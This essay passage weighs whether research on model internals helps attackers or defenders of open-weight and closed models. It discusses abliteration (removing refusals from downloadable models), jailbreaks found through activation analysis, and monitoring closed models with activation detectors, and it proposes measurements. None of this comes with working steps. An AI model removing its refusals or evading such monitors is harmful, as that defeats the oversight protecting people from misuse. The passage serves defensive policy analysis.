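The gap gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a new class of software flaws. Its host can monitor who uses that ability, and software companies have a few months to fix the flaws before a downloadable model can find them too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes, so downloadable models already have abilities useful to attackers. Monitoring closed models is still useful, but it delays this kind of misuse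 more than it prevents it.

Most people running models at home face a longer gap. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a model with about three trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the model would take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more memory than a laptop has. Well-funded attackers can rent suitable computers, but others have to use smaller, weaker models.

Developers can also reduce the dangerous ability itself. Maier reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, deliberately lowered K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights. NPR mentions early research on filtering material about biological weapons out of training data. Defences that rely on refusal all fail if an attacker removes it. These measures can still help then, because removing refusal doesn't give a model knowledge it never had. But they also take the ability away from legitimate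 users, and further training might restore some of it.

### Evidence that would show the balance

The number of abliterated models shows how available they are, but not how much harm they cause. Investigators could learn more by recording which model an offender used, whether someone had removed its refusals, and whether it provided anything the offender couldn't have got from an unmodified model or a search engine. If abliterated models appeared often in such cases and made a real difference, that would be strong evidence of harm from internals research. The comparison should include models uncensored by ordinary fine-tuning, because attackers would have had those without internals research.

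Companies that host models could trace the origin of successful jailbreaks and count how many came from studying the internals of an open model. They could also run an experiment in which two equally skilled red teams attack a closed model with the same budget. One team could analyse the activations of open models, and the other would work only with text. If the first team found no more jailbreaks than the second, publishing research on internals would probably add little risk for closed models.

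Measuring the benefit to defenders requires a similar count. Companies would report how many real attacks their activation detectors caught that a text classifier using similar computing power would have missed at the same false positive rate. For open-weight models, researchers could measure how much time and computing power it takes to remove refusal from each new release without making the model less capable. If those requirements rose steadily, even for attackers who fine-tune, defenders would be making progress.
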